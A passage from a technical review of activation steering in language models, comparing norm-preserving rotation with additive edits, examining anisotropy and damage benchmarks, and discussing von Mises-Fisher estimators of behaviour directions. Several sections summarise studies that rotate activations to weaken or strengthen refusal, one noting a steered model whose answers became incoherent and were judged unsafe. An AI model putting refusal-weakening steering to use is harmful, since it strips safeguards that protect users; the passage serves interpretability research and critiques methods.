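They also used norms to choose the best of several candidate answers. Their score sums the norms of all the tokens in an answer, so longer answers tend to score higher regardless of their average norm. Some of the improvement may come from favoring longer reasoning.

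Familiarity and uncertainty matter for safety research because two sets of prompts can differ in both by accident. If the harmful prompts in a refusal dataset mention rarer substances or people than the harmless ones, the norms of their activations may differ for reasons unrelated to refusal. Researchers can easily check for this by reporting how well the norm alone separates the two sets.

### A sphere needs a centre

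So far every norm and angle has been measured from the origin, the point where all coordinates are zero, but activations don't spread evenly around it. *Latent Undertow* reports a typical angle of only 34.6° between activations from different prompts, while unrelated vectors would be about 90° apart. The smaller angle is a sign of anisotropy, here in the form of a large component that the activations share.

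Mudarisov, Burtsev and State (2026), in *The Geometry of Inference in Transformer Residual Streams*, use a simple model of such a component. Write each activation as

h = r(ρm + √(1 − ρ²) w)

where r is its norm, m is a direction that all activations share, w is a unit vector at right angles to m that differs between activations, and ρ is the cosine of the angle between h and m. For two activations with the same ρ, the cosine of the angle between them is

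ρ² + (1 − ρ²)(w₁·w₂)

If the distinctive parts are unrelated, w₁·w₂ is about zero and the cosine is simply ρ². An angle of 34.6° has a cosine of 0.82, so ρ would be about 0.91 and each activation would lie 25° from the shared direction. The shared component then compresses every other angle as well:

| Angle between the distinctive parts | Angle between the activations, from the origin |
| --- | --- |
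| 30° | 12.5° |
| 60° | 24.3° |
| 90° | 34.6° |
| 180° | 49.7° |

Two activations that are opposite in everything except the shared component would still be only 50° apart. A cosine of 0.8 between two activations would mean they are slightly less similar than activations from unrelated prompts, even though 0.8 sounds high.

A large shared component also makes norms look steadier. In this example, an activation of norm 100 has a shared part of length 91 and a distinctive part of length 42. If the length of the distinctive part varies by 20%, the norm varies by only about 3.5%. Activations can therefore lie in a thin shell around the origin while their distances from the average activation vary much more.

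Subtracting the average activation removes the shared component and changes every angle. A difference-of-means direction s stays the same, because the subtracted vector cancels from both averages, but each activation's concept score changes. If s is at right angles to the shared direction, an activation with a score of 0.1 keeps the same component along s but loses most of its length, so its score rises to 0.24. If s isn't at right angles, the score can even change sign. For example, if positive reviews average 12 along a sentiment direction and negative reviews average 8, both averages are positive when measured from the origin, but become 2 and −2 when measured from their midpoint.

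The choice of centre also affects steering. If the same activation of norm 100 has a concept score of zero and is rotated about the origin to a score of 0.5, every other component shrinks to 87% of its size, and the shared part falls from 91 to 79. The edited activation has a normal length, but it is now 38° from the shared direction, whereas ordinary activations are 25° from it, so it no longer lies where the model's activations normally do.

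Rotating about the average instead would turn only the distinctive part and leave the shared part unchanged. Since the distinctive part has length 42, the concept score measured from the origin could not exceed 0.42, so it could not reach a target of 0.5.

RMSNorm divides by the distance from the origin, so the origin is the right centre for working out what the next block receives. The average activation is a better centre for describing how activations differ from one another, but it depends on the layer and on the texts used to compute it. Attention sinks can also distort it. If one token in a hundred has norm 10,000 and the rest have norm 100, that token contributes at least as much to the average as the other 99 together, so researchers should exclude sinks when computing it.

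## Do norm-preserving edits damage capabilities less?

To test whether preserving the norm protects a model's capabilities, we need to compare two edits that differ only in the norm of the activations they produce. Both edits should use the same behaviour direction, change the same tokens at the same layer, and bring each activation to the same concept score. Rotation and matched addition can meet these conditions, but ordinary addition can only be calibrated to reach the same average score.

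The comparison also has to vary the strength of both methods. Every steering method does more damage as it gets stronger, so a weak rotation will look safer than a strong addition, regardless of what either does to the norm. Plotting damage against effect makes it possible to compare the methods where their effects are equal. If one method has a gate that skips some tokens, the other needs the same gate.

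Damage can also be hard to detect on small benchmarks. Suppose two edits are equally harmful on average, but on 10% of questions only one of the two edited models answers correctly. With 300 questions, the difference between their accuracies has a standard error of 1.8 points. Reducing that to half a point takes about 4,000 questions.

### Truthfulness

The best results for rotation come from You et al., who compared Spherical Steering with ordinary additive steering and other methods on TruthfulQA. In the table, MC1 is the share of multiple-choice questions on which the model gives the best true answer a higher probability than any false one. The other columns show judge models' ratings of free-form answers.

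| Model | Method | MC1 | Truthful | Informative | Truthful × informative |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Unedited | 34.2% | 82.3% | 58.6% | 48.2% |
| | Additive steering | 36.0% | 84.6% | 58.7% | 49.7% |
| | Spherical Steering | 50.0% | 82.1% | 66.6% | 54.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Unedited | 35.9% | 83.7% | 88.9% | 74.4% |
| | Additive steering | 40.2% | 99.0% | 68.6% | 68.0% |
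| | Spherical Steering | 48.7% | 88.0% | 88.4% | 77.8% |

The gap in MC1 is much too large to be chance, since TruthfulQA has 817 questions and each score has a standard error of under two points. The gap in open-ended answers is smaller and harder to interpret, because the last column multiplies the percentage of truthful answers by the percentage of informative ones instead of counting the answers that are both. For Llama, the share that are both could be anywhere from 49% to 67% with rotation and from 43% to 59% with addition.

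On Qwen, addition made answers more truthful but less informative. The model had instructions to reply "I have no comment" unless it was certain, so addition probably made it decline more questions. Putting five worked examples in Qwen's prompt, without steering, gave a product of 76.9%, nearly as high as rotation's.

Spherical Steering also reports no drop in general knowledge, as measured by MMLU, but its test may not measure side effects. Llama's score rose from 60.6% to 62.1% with rotation, compared with 60.7% with addition. However, the paper set aside MMLU questions for training, apparently to build a separate direction toward correct MMLU answers. If so, the score shows how well rotation improves MMLU performance when designed to do so. A test for side effects would steer the model toward truthfulness and then ask it the MMLU questions. The 1.5-point gain is also within the noise for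 a test set of 800 questions.

The same reading applies to their other benchmarks. On StoryCloze, which asks for the sensible ending to a short story, accuracy rose from 74.7% to 79.0% with addition and to 89.1% with rotation. These gains are good evidence that their method is effective, but not evidence about damage to capabilities.

Their strength sweep is more informative about damage. They steered the base version of Llama-3.1-8B at one layer and increased the maximum fraction of the way that each activation could turn toward the truthful direction:

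| Rotation strength | MC1 | Truthful | Informative | Truthful × informative |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unedited | 27.1% | 37.9% | 95.8% | 36.2% |
| 0.4 | 32.4% | 48.8% | 96.5% | 47.1% |
| 0.6 | 37.1% | 75.4% | 71.6% | 54.0% |
| 0.8 | 44.4% | 93.6% | 25.3% | 23.7% |
| 1.0 | 46.2% | 96.9% | 11.7% | 11.4% |

At full strength, rotation made almost every answer truthful but almost none useful. The norm stayed the same, so preserving it did not prevent the damage. MC1 kept rising as the free-form answers got worse, which makes it a poor warning sign. Addition failed in the same way on Qwen, but it may have been too strong there. Testing both methods on Qwen at a range of strengths would have settled this.

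You et al. did sweep both methods in a separate analysis of effective rank. They stacked token activations as rows of a matrix and used its singular values to estimate how many directions the rows spread across. Pushing every activation toward one direction makes the rows more alike and lowers the effective rank, so they treated the drop as a measure of damage.

The comparison covered ten strengths each of rotation and addition at layer 14 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. When effective rank had fallen by about 50, multiple-choice accuracy was 8 to 10 points higher with rotation than with addition. Rotation also improved open-ended answers over a wide range of strengths, while addition left them unchanged or made them worse.

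This is the closest they come to a matched test, but effective rank is a rough measure of damage. As usually defined, it doesn't change when every activation becomes 20% longer. If activations have similar norms and both edits bring them to the same concept score, rotation and addition will reduce the rank by about the same amount. Matching the edits on rank therefore roughly matches them on angle, leaving only a modest difference in length. It would be surprising if that alone explained a gap of 8 to 10 points.

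### Refusal

Vu and Nguyen measured side effects while steering refusal in six models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They rotated activations to 36 evenly spaced target angles, some strengthening refusal and others weakening it, and ran a set of short benchmarks at each angle. With the adaptive version of Angular Steering, which edits only activations that already lean toward refusal, most scores stayed close to the unedited model's, and some were higher. The exception was Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, whose scores fell on every benchmark at angles between 160° and 280°.

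Each benchmark had only 100 questions, so a single score could be off by five points or more. The results rule out a collapse in most of the models, but they could easily miss a loss of two or three points.

Without the adaptive rule, which determines which activations to edit, the two smallest models often produced incoherent text, and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct sometimes answered English prompts with refusals in Chinese. The versions with and without the rule both preserve the norm, so the rule explains the difference.

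Vu and Nguyen did not run the same benchmarks on tuned addition. They compared their fixed steering plane with the plane that contains the activation and the refusal direction, which is where addition moves an activation. They then used the unedited model to measure the perplexity of the steered model's answers. These are the highest values at any angle:

| Model | Unedited | Fixed plane | Plane of activation and refusal direction |
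| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 2.6 | 2.7 | 33.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 14.9 | 15.7 | 62.2 |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 2.2 | 2.3 | 35.1 |

They conclude that the second plane overlaps with unrelated features. A simpler explanation is that edits in that plane can be much larger. If a fifth of an activation's length lies in the fixed plane, even the largest turn within that plane moves the whole activation by only 23°. In the second plane the entire activation turns, and a full circle includes one angle at which it lies entirely along the refusal direction and another at which it points opposite to its original direction. Benchmark scores in the second plane recovered near 90°, where the edit is directional ablation with the norm restored and most activations barely move.

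Both columns come from rotations at constant norm, so the table doesn't test whether changing the norm is harmful. Perplexity is also a poor measure of capability here, because it depends on what kind of answer the model gives. Rotation in the fixed plane lowered the perplexity of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's answers from 14.9 to 9.4, averaged over all angles, but this doesn't show that steering made the model more capable.

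Bunin and colleagues compared several methods for making models refuse more harmful requests. A judge model rated the answers, and they measured side effects with ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, and perplexity on Wikipedia text. The trained vector in the table is an additive method that learns its direction by gradient descent, and Stiefel rotation is one of two versions of their own method:

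| Model | Method | Answers judged unsafe | ARC-Challenge | Perplexity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | Unedited | 52% | 40% | 26.4 |
| | Angular Steering | 47% | 42% | 27.7 |
| | Spherical Steering | 20% | 31% | 4,603 |
| | Trained vector | 2% | 43% | 35.8 |
| | Stiefel rotation | 0% | 41% | 26.1 |
| Falcon3-7B-Base | Unedited | 73% | 80% | 6.1 |
| | Angular Steering | 69% | 79% | 6.2 |
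| | Spherical Steering | 67% | 51% | 8.4 |
| | Trained vector | 69% | 80% | 6.1 |
| | Stiefel rotation | 29% | 81% | 6.1 |

Preserving the norm doesn't guarantee a working model. Three of these four methods preserve it exactly, and they include both the best and the worst. On the DeepSeek model, the additive vector raised perplexity by about a third, while Spherical Steering raised it 174-fold.

Rotation may not explain the good results of Bunin and colleagues' own method, because they trained it with a penalty for changing the model's output on harmless prompts, which is close to training it to do well on the damage measures. The method also doesn't use the same behaviour direction as the other methods. On the DeepSeek model, a learned rotation in two dimensions did not strengthen refusal, and the full effect required 20 to 35 dimensions.

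Damage to a model can become a safety problem, as it did with the third model Bunin and colleagues tested, a small Qwen model that already refused every harmful prompt. When they used Spherical Steering to push it further toward refusal, its perplexity rose from 9.5 to 1,008. One judge then rated 43% of its answers unsafe, and a second rated 81% unsafe. They attribute these ratings to the judges misreading broken text, which seems right given the perplexity. Still, the model had stopped giving clear refusals. An engineer who looked only at the safety scores would have misunderstood what had happened.

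Dang and Ngo report that Selective Steering kept perplexity stable and left benchmark scores almost unchanged, and they partly credit norm preservation. But the published formula for Angular Steering, which did worse in their tests, also preserves the norm, so the improvement probably has another cause. Testing whether permanent norm-preserving edits to a model's weights do less damage would also require a matched comparison.

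### The matched comparison

Aparin and Gaintseva come much closer to a fair test. They compared six edits:

| Edit | Preserves the norm | Gives every token the same concept score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary addition | No | No |
| Addition, then rescaling to the original norm | Yes | No |
| Matched addition | No | Yes |
| Rotation by a fixed angle | Yes | No |
| Rotation to a target score | Yes | Yes |
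| Rotation to a target score, with a norm scale | No | Yes |

They tested seven Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The tasks were to make answers more truthful (TruthfulQA), text more positive (SST-2 and IMDB, two sets of film reviews) and text less toxic (CivilComments). For each model and task, they computed one difference-of-means direction from 256 pairs of examples and used it for all six edits. They edited every token at a single layer, three-quarters of the way through the model.

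The target concept scores were 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. For edits that can't set each token's score, a search found the strength that made the average score match the target. The experiments used one random seed and two splits of the data, and measured damage by the perplexity ratio and MMLU.

Matched addition and rotation to a target score give the cleanest comparison, because both leave each activation pointing in exactly the same direction. At low scores, they did about equally well on every measure. At high scores, preserving the norm did more damage, with rotation giving much higher perplexity and lower MMLU accuracy. Average task performance was similar, though it varied between models and datasets.

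Aparin and Gaintseva then varied the norm directly. They rotated activations to each target score and multiplied the norm by 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 or 1.2. The table shows their averages for a preserved norm and a 20% larger one, with task gains in percentage points.

| Target score | Perplexity ratio, norm preserved | Perplexity ratio, norm × 1.2 | Task gain, norm preserved | Task gain, norm × 1.2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
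| 0.1 | 1.10 | 1.12 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| 0.3 | 1.71 | 1.69 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 0.5 | 7.98 | 6.21 | 6.7 | 7.3 |
| 0.7 | 151.8 | 83.5 | 3.5 | 4.8 |

At a target of 0.7, lengthening the activation cut the perplexity ratio by a factor of 1.8, and task gains stayed within 2.5 points of one another across all four norm scales. This is the paper's headline result, but the edited model is useless in both cases. If the unedited model has a perplexity of 10, the edited model has a perplexity of about 1,500 without lengthening and about 800 with it.

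The row for 0.3 matters more in practice, because an engineer choosing from this table would stop near that score. Steering to 0.3 captured most of the available task gain, and the norm scale made almost no difference to either the gain or the damage. With the norm preserved, going from 0.3 to 0.5 added less than a point of task gain and more than quadrupled perplexity, and going on to 0.7 lost much of the gain.

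The benefit of extra length at high scores seems real, even with only one seed. At a score of 0.7, the longest activations gave the lowest perplexity in all 70 runs. They did so in 62 runs at 0.5 and in 40 at 0.3. At 0.1 the pattern reversed, and one of the two shorter settings gave the lowest perplexity in 51 runs. The paper doesn't explain why it counts 70 runs, when seven models, four datasets and two splits should make 56.

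Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, the largest model, was the most fragile. With the norm preserved, its perplexity ratio was 1.96 at a target of 0.3 and 453 at 0.7. Making the activation 20% longer lowered the ratio to 282 at 0.7, and even at 0.3 lowered it slightly, to 1.78.

For an activation that starts near a score of zero, matched addition to a score of 0.7 is the same edit as a rotation to that score with a norm scale of 1.40. That scale is outside the sweep's range, but the trend from 0.9 to 1.2 suggests the perplexity ratio would still be in the tens. Matched addition is less destructive than strict rotation at that strength, but it probably isn't safe.

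Changing an activation's direction affected perplexity more than changing its length. In the runs that moved activations out of the usual plane, turning the part perpendicular to the behaviour direction by 0.2 radians (about 11°) raised perplexity by 22–23% on average. The increase was 15–21% for random directions and 32–43% for the directions along which activations vary most. Making the activation 20% longer at a target score of 0.3 changed average perplexity by about 1%.

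The difference between the methods should disappear toward the end of the network, but the experiments didn't test this because they edited only one layer.

### Does rescaling ordinary addition help?

A simpler way to preserve the norm is to add the vector and then rescale the result to the activation's original length. Rescaling doesn't change the result's direction, so this is a second clean test of the effect of length.

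The paper reports that rescaling made little difference, but Aparin and Gaintseva (2026) wrote in a June blog post that it "worsens generation quality". The paper's plots support the first account, since the two methods differ only slightly in task performance and perplexity at most target scores. The post gives no numbers. It may be describing the highest target scores, where the norm-scale results also suggest that shortening an activation does harm. The case for norm preservation depends on rescaling reducing the damage, and on either account it doesn't.

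The paper also compares rescaled addition with rotation by a fixed angle, tuning both to the same average concept score. Both preserve the norm, but at high scores fixed-angle rotation had much higher perplexity, so something other than the norm must explain the difference.

Aparin and Gaintseva point to how the turning is spread across tokens. Attention sinks could be important here, because adding a fixed vector barely turns them, with or without rescaling, while fixed-angle rotation turns them as far as any other token. If the edit included the first token of each test passage, as "every token position" implies, it would have disturbed the main sink. Researchers could check this by repeating the perplexity test without editing the first token.

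### Why the studies disagree

The largest problem is that most studies don't match the size of the edits they compare. You et al. tuned each method separately, and Bunin et al. report each method at its best configuration, but neither approach ensures that activations turn by similar angles. The 174-fold rise in perplexity that Bunin et al. found for Spherical Steering is close to the 152-fold average that Aparin and Gaintseva found for strict rotation to a score of 0.7. So Bunin et al.'s version of Spherical Steering probably turned activations very far, and an equally strong addition might have broken the model too.

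Spherical Steering also differs from the additive baseline in having a gate. When You and colleagues removed the gate on Qwen, rotation still beat addition at moderate strengths, so the gate doesn't explain all of rotation's advantage. But open-ended answers got sharply worse above a strength of 0.6 without the gate, and held up even at full strength with it. Addition could use the same gate, and a fair comparison would include it.

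The gate may also have affected the effective-rank analysis, which was supposed to exclude it. According to the appendix, You and colleagues disabled the gate by setting its threshold to 0.999. In their formula, a threshold that high would switch steering off for most tokens, so they probably meant −0.999. Even then, steering strength would depend on the token's concept score. With their suggested value for the gate's other constant, a token scoring −0.1 would be rotated at 98% of full strength, one scoring 0 at 50%, and one scoring 0.1 at 2%. If they used the published formula, the "ungated" rotation still mostly edited tokens with negative scores, which are the ones that pointed the wrong way.

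Gating could inflate multiple-choice scores in particular. The model scores each candidate answer by computing its probability token by token while the steering is active. Activations for tokens in a false answer are more likely to point away from the truthful direction, so the gate will tend to edit them more. A large edit can make the tokens that follow less likely, which lowers the false answer's score. The model would then do better on the test partly because steering disrupted how it processes false answers, without becoming more truthful when it writes its own. This is a conjecture, but it would explain why MC1 kept rising in the strength sweep after the free answers had become useless.

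The number of edited layers also affects the results. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, editing three layers instead of one raised the product of truthful and informative ratings from 52.2% to 74.4%, with little change in MC1. That gain is more than four times the gap between rotation and addition in the main results of You et al. With four or five layers, both measures fell. Researchers who compare methods that edit different numbers of layers could easily mistake this effect for an advantage of one kind of edit.

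Finally, the studies use different measures of success. You and colleagues emphasize multiple-choice accuracy and the quality of free answers, while Aparin and Gaintseva emphasize perplexity on unrelated text. A method can outperform another on the first kind of measure and do worse on the second, so the studies' results conflict less than their conclusions do. Aparin and Gaintseva also found that rotation performed best overall on the steering tasks, especially at low concept scores, and that matched addition kept text quality the most stable.

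The evidence on refusal is still indirect. Aparin and Gaintseva's matched experiment covered truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity, while the refusal experiments of Vu and Nguyen and of Bunin and colleagues did not match the angles. If refusal behaves like the other concepts, preserving the norm should matter very little up to a score of about 0.3 and do harm well above it. But changing the model's behaviour may take a higher score for refusal than for sentiment, which would put engineers in the range where the norm matters.

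A fairly easy direct test would steer a model toward refusal with rotation and with matched addition at several depths, leaving the first token unedited. Some edits would come just before the final normalization, where the two methods should agree almost exactly. The test would also count refusals of harmless requests, because a model that refuses everything can get a perfect safety score.

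## Estimating a behaviour direction with spherical statistics

Rotation, addition and ablation all need a behaviour direction, and even researchers who rotate activations usually estimate it with ordinary averages. For example, You et al. take a difference of means between raw activations and only then scale it to length 1. If only direction matters, this is a little inconsistent, because activations with large norms have more influence on the averages. Directional statistics, a field developed for data such as wind directions and the magnetism of rocks, has estimators that treat every observation as a unit vector from the start.

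### The von Mises-Fisher distribution

The simplest bell-shaped distribution on a sphere is the von Mises-Fisher distribution, or vMF. In p dimensions, its density at a unit vector u is

f(u) = C_p(κ) exp(κ μ·u)

where μ is the mean direction and κ is the concentration. The density is highest at μ and falls as u turns away from it. When κ is 0, every direction is equally likely, and a larger κ brings the vectors closer to μ. The factor C_p(κ) makes the total probability equal 1:

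C_p(κ) = κ^(p/2 − 1) / [(2π)^(p/2) I_(p/2 − 1)(κ)]

Here I is a modified Bessel function, which software evaluates numerically.

Maximum likelihood picks the μ and κ that make the observed vectors most probable. For n unit vectors, the logarithm of their joint probability density is

n log C_p(κ) + κ μ·(u₁ + … + u_n)

Only the second term contains μ. For any positive κ, it is largest when μ points the same way as the sum, so the estimate is the normalized sum of the unit vectors:

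μ̂ = (u₁ + … + u_n) / ‖u₁ + … + u_n‖

The mean resultant length, R̄, is the length of that sum divided by n. It is 1 if all the vectors point in the same direction and near 0 if they cancel, and it equals the average cosine between the vectors and μ̂.

The estimate of κ depends on the data only through R̄. The exact equation sets a ratio of two Bessel functions equal to R̄ and has no simple solution. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Hyperspherical Geometry of CLIP Latent Space*, use a standard approximation from 2005:

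κ ≈ R̄(p − R̄²) / (1 − R̄²)

An R̄ of 0.5 gives a κ of about 1.8 in three dimensions and about 2,730 in 4,096 dimensions. So κ is comparable only between datasets of the same dimension, and a value in the thousands can describe vectors that are only loosely aligned. In the 4,096-dimensional case, the typical vector lies 60° from the mean direction μ, and nearly all lie between 58° and 62° from it. The vMF distribution there resembles a thin ring around μ more than a cluster at μ, because a high-dimensional sphere has so little area close to any one point.

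R̄ is easier to interpret. In *Token Homogenization under Positional Bias*, Yusupov, Maksimov and colleagues (2025) used it to measure how alike the tokens of a film review become inside Llama-3 8B, Gemma 7B and Qwen-2.5 7B, and found notably higher values in later layers. They also point out that measures based on singular values don't distinguish vectors that point the same way from vectors that point in opposite directions. A vector and its exact opposite lie on a single axis, so such a measure treats them as identical, but their R̄ is 0.

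### Normalizing the differences between paired prompts

Nguyen and Leng (2025), in *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, apply the vMF to differences between activations. Their method, SAND (Sum of Activation-based Normalized Differences), has four steps:

1. Collect pairs of prompts that differ in the concept, such as a question with a correct answer and the same question with an incorrect one.
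2. Subtract the second activation in each pair from the first.
3. Divide each difference by its own length.
4. Add the results.

If the normalized differences follow a von Mises-Fisher (vMF) distribution, the direction of their sum is the maximum-likelihood estimate of the mean direction. Skipping the third step of the procedure gives the ordinary mean difference.

Suppose three pairs give differences of length 1, 1 and 10. The first two point along one axis, and the third points along another at right angles to it. The ordinary sum is (2, 10), which is 79° from the first axis because the long difference dominates. SAND normalizes the differences first, giving each the same weight, so the sum is (2, 1), which is 27° from the first axis.

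The better estimate depends on why the lengths differ. If the concept shifts every activation by the same vector and the rest is random noise of a fixed size, the ordinary mean is the maximum-likelihood estimate. If the noise grows with the shift, a long difference points no more accurately than a short one, so equal weights make sense. If the shift varies from pair to pair but the noise doesn't, long differences are the most reliable, and the best estimate gives them even more weight than the ordinary mean does.

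Nguyen and Leng also tried a version that applies Park and colleagues' proposed whitening before measuring the lengths in the third step. This version still adds up the original differences, so the ordinary mean and the two forms of SAND differ only in the weight they give each pair.

### How much normalization changes

Nguyen and Leng estimated a truthfulness direction in Llama 2 models from six question-and-answer examples, and a utility direction from 20 to 1,000 pairs of scenarios in which one was more pleasant or useful than the other. Both forms of SAND gave nearly the same directions as the ordinary mean difference, especially from the middle layers onward. Principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the axis along which data vary most, gave quite different directions.

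They suggest that anisotropy explains why SAND and the ordinary mean agree. The similar lengths of the differences seem a likelier explanation, because subtraction cancels whatever component the two activations share. Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, measured these lengths in Llama 2-7B-Chat using 500 pairs for each of 36 behaviours. In every dataset, the lengths had a roughly bell-shaped distribution with a small spread relative to the average. With 100 pairs, an R̄ of 0.5, and lengths that vary by 20% independently of direction, the ordinary and normalized estimates would be only about 2° apart.

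The choice of prompts changes the direction far more. Braun tried seven prompt formats, some with instructions or worked examples, and compared the resulting directions for the same behaviour. Their cosines ranged from 0.07 to 0.86, or angles from 86° down to 31°, yet no format steered clearly better than the others on average. If directions that far apart can work about equally well, a 2° correction is unlikely to matter much.

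R̄ may be more useful than the corrected direction. Braun measured how closely the individual differences lined up with their mean, which is almost the same quantity. Behaviours with better agreement were easier to steer, and fewer of their test prompts moved the wrong way. The share that did ranged from 3% to 50% across behaviours.

Braun's data also give a rough idea of typical R̄ values. The differences were on average about twice as long as their mean vector for the most steerable behaviours, and more than four times as long for the least steerable. Since the lengths varied little, R̄ must have been about 0.5 for the most steerable behaviours and below 0.25 for the least. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) builds on an idealized argument in which all directions that make a concept more likely are parallel, which would put R̄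 near 1. Some of the shortfall is noise from individual prompts. The results are correlations from one older model and multiple-choice questions, but R̄ takes almost no compute, and engineers could use it to detect when one direction fits a behaviour badly.

### SAND's results on benchmarks

Nguyen and Leng tested SAND inside an existing monitoring method that uses a direction in the model's activations to choose among candidate answers. The method normally finds the direction with PCA. These are the percentages of questions it answered correctly with each kind of direction, averaged over Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters except where noted:

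| Benchmark | PCA | SAND |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TruthfulQA (multiple choice) | 60.7 | 62.3 |
| OpenBookQA (general knowledge) | 59.2 | 64.2 |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday concepts) | 68.7 | 69.0 |
| ARC-Easy (science) | 86.4 | 87.3 |
| ARC-Challenge (harder science) | 65.7 | 66.7 |
| RACE (reading comprehension, 7B only) | 45.9 | 49.9 |

The gains are consistent but mostly small. On TruthfulQA they ranged from 1.3 to 2.0 points per model, about one standard error for a single score. The largest gain, nine points for the 70B model on OpenBookQA, accounts for most of the average gain on that benchmark. The PCA scores come from an earlier paper, and Nguyen and Leng left out two RACE results because they couldn't reproduce them closely enough.

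More importantly, the tables don't include the ordinary mean difference. It points in nearly the same direction as SAND, so it would probably have scored about the same. Averaging differences therefore probably works better than PCA on these tasks, whether or not one normalizes them first.

SAND's advantage over PCA looked larger in a steering test, but that comparison has a similar problem. Nguyen and Leng reran Park and colleagues' "king" and "queen" test on Llama 2-7B, using 15 texts whose most likely next word was "king". SAND's male-to-female vector made "queen" more likely, and its lowercase-to-uppercase vector made "King" more likely. The PCA vectors did the opposite. But a principal component's sign is arbitrary, so PCA may have found useful axes with the wrong signs. A wrong sign can't explain, however, why PCA's French-to-Spanish vector, which shouldn't affect capitalization, shifted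 "king" toward uppercase.

### Refusal data rarely come in pairs

SAND requires paired examples, but refusal datasets usually consist of one list of harmful prompts and another of harmless ones. A request for help with a burglary, for example, has no natural counterpart in a list of cooking and homework questions.

The pairing affects SAND's direction but not the ordinary mean difference, which is always the harmful mean minus the harmless mean when the two lists are the same size. SAND's direction changes because the length of each difference depends on which two prompts it connects. For example, suppose the harmful prompts have activations (2, 0) and (2, 4), and the harmless ones have (0, 0) and (0, 3). Pairing them in that order gives a SAND direction 13° from the first axis, and swapping the partners gives one 4° from it. The ordinary mean difference is 14° from that axis either way.

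One could remove the arbitrary choice by taking the difference between every harmful prompt and every harmless one, normalizing each difference, and adding them. With 128 prompts of each kind, that makes 16,384 differences. But they come from only 256 prompts, so a κ fitted as though they were independent would mean very little.

Researchers could also write a harmless counterpart to each harmful request, keeping the topic and wording as close as possible. This would make refusal data more like the truthfulness data that SAND handles well and remove some of the accidental differences between the two lists.

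The lack of pairs also changes what the direction represents. With pairs, each normalized difference is a point on the sphere, and the behaviour direction is the centre of those points. When there are no pairs, the direction is the difference between the means of two sets of activations, which isn't the centre of either set. Activations share a large common component, so those from harmful and harmless prompts can both be almost at right angles to the refusal direction.

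You and colleagues use the vMF in a way that blurs this distinction. Their gate decides how strongly to steer each token by comparing two vMF densities, one centred on the truthful direction s and the other on its exact opposite, −s. Real activations for true and false answers don't gather around two opposite poles. The formula still gives a usable gate, because the constants cancel and the "probability" that an activation is truthful reduces to

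1 / (1 + exp(−2κc))

where c is the concept score. This is an ordinary S-shaped curve, and κ sets how steep it is. A κ of 20 makes a sharp gate, but as the concentration of an actual vMF in 4,096 dimensions it would be almost indistinguishable from no concentration at all, with an R̄ of about 0.005. The gate's success or failure therefore says nothing about whether activations follow a vMF.

### The path between two mean directions

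For unpaired data, the spherical counterpart of a mean difference is a path between two points. Divide every activation by its norm, then compute a mean direction for the harmless prompts, m₀, and another for the harmful prompts, m₁. The angle between them is θ = arccos(m₀·m₁). The shortest path on the sphere runs along the great circle through both, and the slerp formula gives each point on it, with m₀ and m₁ in place of the activation and the behaviour direction. The path leaves m₀ in the direction

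v₀ = (m₁ − cos θ m₀) / sin θ

which is at right angles to m₀. The path curves, so the direction of travel changes along the way. The straight difference m₁ − m₀ matches it exactly at the midpoint and differs from it by θ/2 at each end. If the two mean directions are 10° apart, the largest discrepancy is 5°, and a single behaviour direction is still a good approximation.

Normalizing the activations before averaging can change the direction more. Suppose the raw harmless mean is (100, 0) and the raw harmful mean is (90, 10), which is about 9% shorter. Their difference is (−10, 10), which points 135° from the first axis. Much of that difference arises because the harmful mean is shorter. After scaling both means to length 1, the difference points 93° from the first axis, almost at right angles to the harmless mean.

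The error matters most for ablation. Removing the raw direction from the harmless mean would rotate the mean by 45°, while removing the corrected direction would rotate it by only 3°. The size of the error depends on how much the two lists differ in average norm. If the average norms differed by 1% and the angle between the means stayed the same, the raw and corrected directions would be only about 5° apart, so researchers can compare the average norms to see whether they need the correction. Vu and Nguyen largely avoid the problem by recording activations just after normalization.

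An engineer still has to decide how to apply the path to prompts whose activations don't start at m₀. Moving an activation toward m₁ would make it more like the average harmful prompt in every respect, including topic. The engineer could instead rotate the activation by a chosen angle in the plane of m₀ and m₁, which leaves everything outside that plane unchanged. Selective Steering does this but finds its plane a different way.

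*Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) calculates a separate movement for each activation. It moves the activation across the sphere toward regions where examples of the wanted behaviour are common and examples of the unwanted behaviour are rare, then restores the original norm. This avoids relying on two averages, but it requires estimating where each kind of example is common, which is harder than estimating a mean.

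### Does a von Mises-Fisher distribution fit activations?

The best direct test comes from Mudarisov and colleagues, who compared five distributions on six models. They ran each model on 1,024 passages of web text, each 256 tokens long, and recorded the activation at the last token after every block. They then fitted the distributions to the directions of the final activations:

- **Uniform sphere:** every direction is equally likely.
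- **Spherical cap:** every direction within a certain angle of the mean is equally likely, and no others occur.
- **Single vMF:** directions gather around one mean.
- **vMF mixture:** directions form up to 64 clusters, each with its own mean.
- **Projected normal:** draw vectors from a Gaussian distribution and divide each by its norm. The Gaussian can be wide along some directions and narrow along others.

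To test the fits, they took passages from documents they had held out and looked at each passage's activation partway through the model. They counted how many other passages had final activations closer to it, in angle, than its own final activation was. A good model of the final activations should predict this fraction at each layer. The table gives the average error on a logarithmic scale, where 0.3 means that predictions were typically off by a factor of two:

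| Model | Uniform sphere | Single vMF | vMF mixture | Projected normal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-2B | 0.537 | 0.329 | 0.086 | 0.033 |
| Gemma-7B | 1.910 | 0.348 | 0.102 | 0.103 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.278 | 0.429 | 0.195 | 0.117 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.657 | 0.642 | 0.186 | 0.139 |
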